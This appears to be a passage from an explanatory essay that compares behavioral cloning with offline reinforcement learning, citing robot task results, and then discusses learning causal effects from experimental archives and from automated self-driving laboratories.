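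Here $N$ is the amount of data, $|S|$ is the number of possible situations and $H$ is how many steps ahead matter. $C^*$ is 1 if the records come from the best possible behavior and grows as they cover that behavior less well. The first term for copying represents the human-level cap. It doesn't contain $N$, so more records of imperfect people don't remove it. The offline limit shrinks to zero as records accumulate, but only if people sometimes took the actions that the best behavior requires. If nobody ever took one of those actions, $C^*$ is infinite and the limit guarantees nothing.

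Kumar and colleagues show that when the records come from a perfect expert, no method can be guaranteed to do better than copying. Offline learning, which uses the recorded results of actions, has an advantage when the agent starts from different situations than the expert did, or when only a few moments are critical. For example, a robot crossing a wide room can take many paths and only has to be precise at the doorway. Offline learning can discover this from the results, whereas copying treats every step as equally important. Offline learning also does well on long tasks when the records include mistakes, because it can learn from them how to recover.

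They tested these predictions with simulated robots that learned from scripted demonstrations. The table shows how often each method succeeded with the same amount of data.

| Task | Copying, expert data | Offline, expert data, untuned | Offline, expert data, tuned | Offline, data with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, then grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open, then grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
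| Pick, place, open, then grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

The offline method needed careful tuning to beat copying on expert data, and its biggest gains came from data that included failed attempts. The two methods were much closer on four tasks with human demonstrations. Tuned offline learning was ahead on hammering (78% against 71%), behind on opening a door (79% against 86%) and about level on the other two. These comparisons are with a system trained to copy the expert, so they don't show that the robots outperformed the expert.

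Later papers report similar results. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) found no real difference between copying and an offline method on expert data from many kinds of robot, but the offline method scored 54.6 against 49.7 for copying on one dataset with many poor attempts. *MAC-v2* (2026) describes copying as a strong baseline that offline methods struggle to improve on when most demonstrations are nearly expert. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) states that successful demonstrations are comparatively easy to collect for robots, and warns that offline methods can be too pessimistic because they penalize unfamiliar actions.

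This may help explain why large-scale robot control still relies mainly on copying demonstrations, as Park and Levine (2026) report in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*. They also found that copying can fail for reasons unrelated to the amount of data. In their simulations, a robot that chose each movement separately almost always failed, even with unlimited fresh demonstrations. It did much better when it committed to half a second of movement at a time.

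*Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026) is only an apparent counterexample, because it doesn't compare learning from comments with learning from measured results. In its experiment, copying guided by written comments on the demonstrations matched or beat several offline methods, but the researchers had converted those same comments into the rewards for the offline methods.

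### Records that already contain experiments

Many archives contain deliberate interventions, so the argument about confounding is weaker than it looks. In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets the drug. When a biologist changes one amino acid in a protein and measures the new structure, the difference shows what the change did. Software chose the inputs for Code World Model's traces, so no hidden factor like severity could have influenced both the input and the output. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) describes a laboratory result in the same notation as the drug example, as an outcome $y$ drawn from $P(y \mid do(a))$. A model trained on such records learns what actions cause, although it never acted itself.

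Scientific papers report many of these interventions, so a language model can learn about some of them from text. But a model that learns only from an archive can't choose the next experiment. Suppose a material melts somewhere in a range of 1,024 degrees, and each test shows only whether it has melted at a given temperature. A chemist who always tests the middle of the remaining range finds the melting point to within one degree in ten tests. An archive of ten tests at random temperatures would narrow it down to about 170 degrees on average, and it would take around 2,000 random tests to match the chemist. A large enough archive would give the same answer, so this limits efficiency, not what a model can learn in principle. But if each test costs a thousand dollars or harms a patient, researchers may be able to run ten tests but not 2,000.

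Archives also leave out experiments that nobody thought of and many that failed. The Protein Data Bank, for example, omits most failed bindings.

### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

Automated laboratories, often called self-driving laboratories, let a program choose the next experiment. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a cycle in which the program selects an experiment based on the information it has so far and translates it into instructions for robots. After the robots carry out the experiment, the program analyzes the result, updates its model and selects again. A-Lab, from 2023, makes inorganic materials this way, and SAMPLE, from 2024, designs, builds and tests proteins.

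The model that learns from the results is usually small and specific to the task. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) describes a robot that searched for a better photocatalyst, a material that uses light to drive a chemical reaction. The experiments had ten variables, and the robot built a predictive model from its own results. It chose what to try by Bayesian optimization, which considers both how good a result is likely to be and how uncertain the prediction is. Offline learning is pessimistic about uncertain choices, but here uncertainty makes a recipe more attractive because the robot can test it.

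In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026), a robot mixed dyes to match a target color, defined by how much light the mixture absorbs at each wavelength. It ran six campaigns of 48 rounds each, more than 24 hours in total, with no human help. With a commercial language model in place of Bayesian optimization, the robot matched the targets in fewer rounds. Mixing dyes is easier than finding a drug, and the paper compared the model with another algorithm, not with a chemist. The result is evidence that a model that has learned a good deal from text can choose experiments efficiently, which fits Patel's view that human data is a useful start for learning from the world.

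An agent can learn from experience without any change to its model's weights. *LabEvolver* (2026) turns an agent's past laboratory trials into stored skills, strategies and safety lessons for it to consult later. The agent can't use anything it doesn't store or can't find again. This falls short of the continual training that Sutton and Javed want.

These laboratories are also slow and expensive compared with training on text. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* notes that results are noisy, that the available instruments and safety rules limit what a program can try, and that other laboratories still need to replicate its findings. *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* (2026) lists when to trust the learned model as an open question. The paper avoids some of the expense of comparing methods for choosing experiments by using published tables of results as a laboratory.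 A program picks an experiment, looks up its result in the table and picks again, but it can't test an experiment that isn't in the table.

An automated laboratory's log can also become training data for other models. If the log includes everything the program had seen when it chose each experiment, no unrecorded factor can have influenced both the choice and the result, as the severity of patients' illness did at the hospital.
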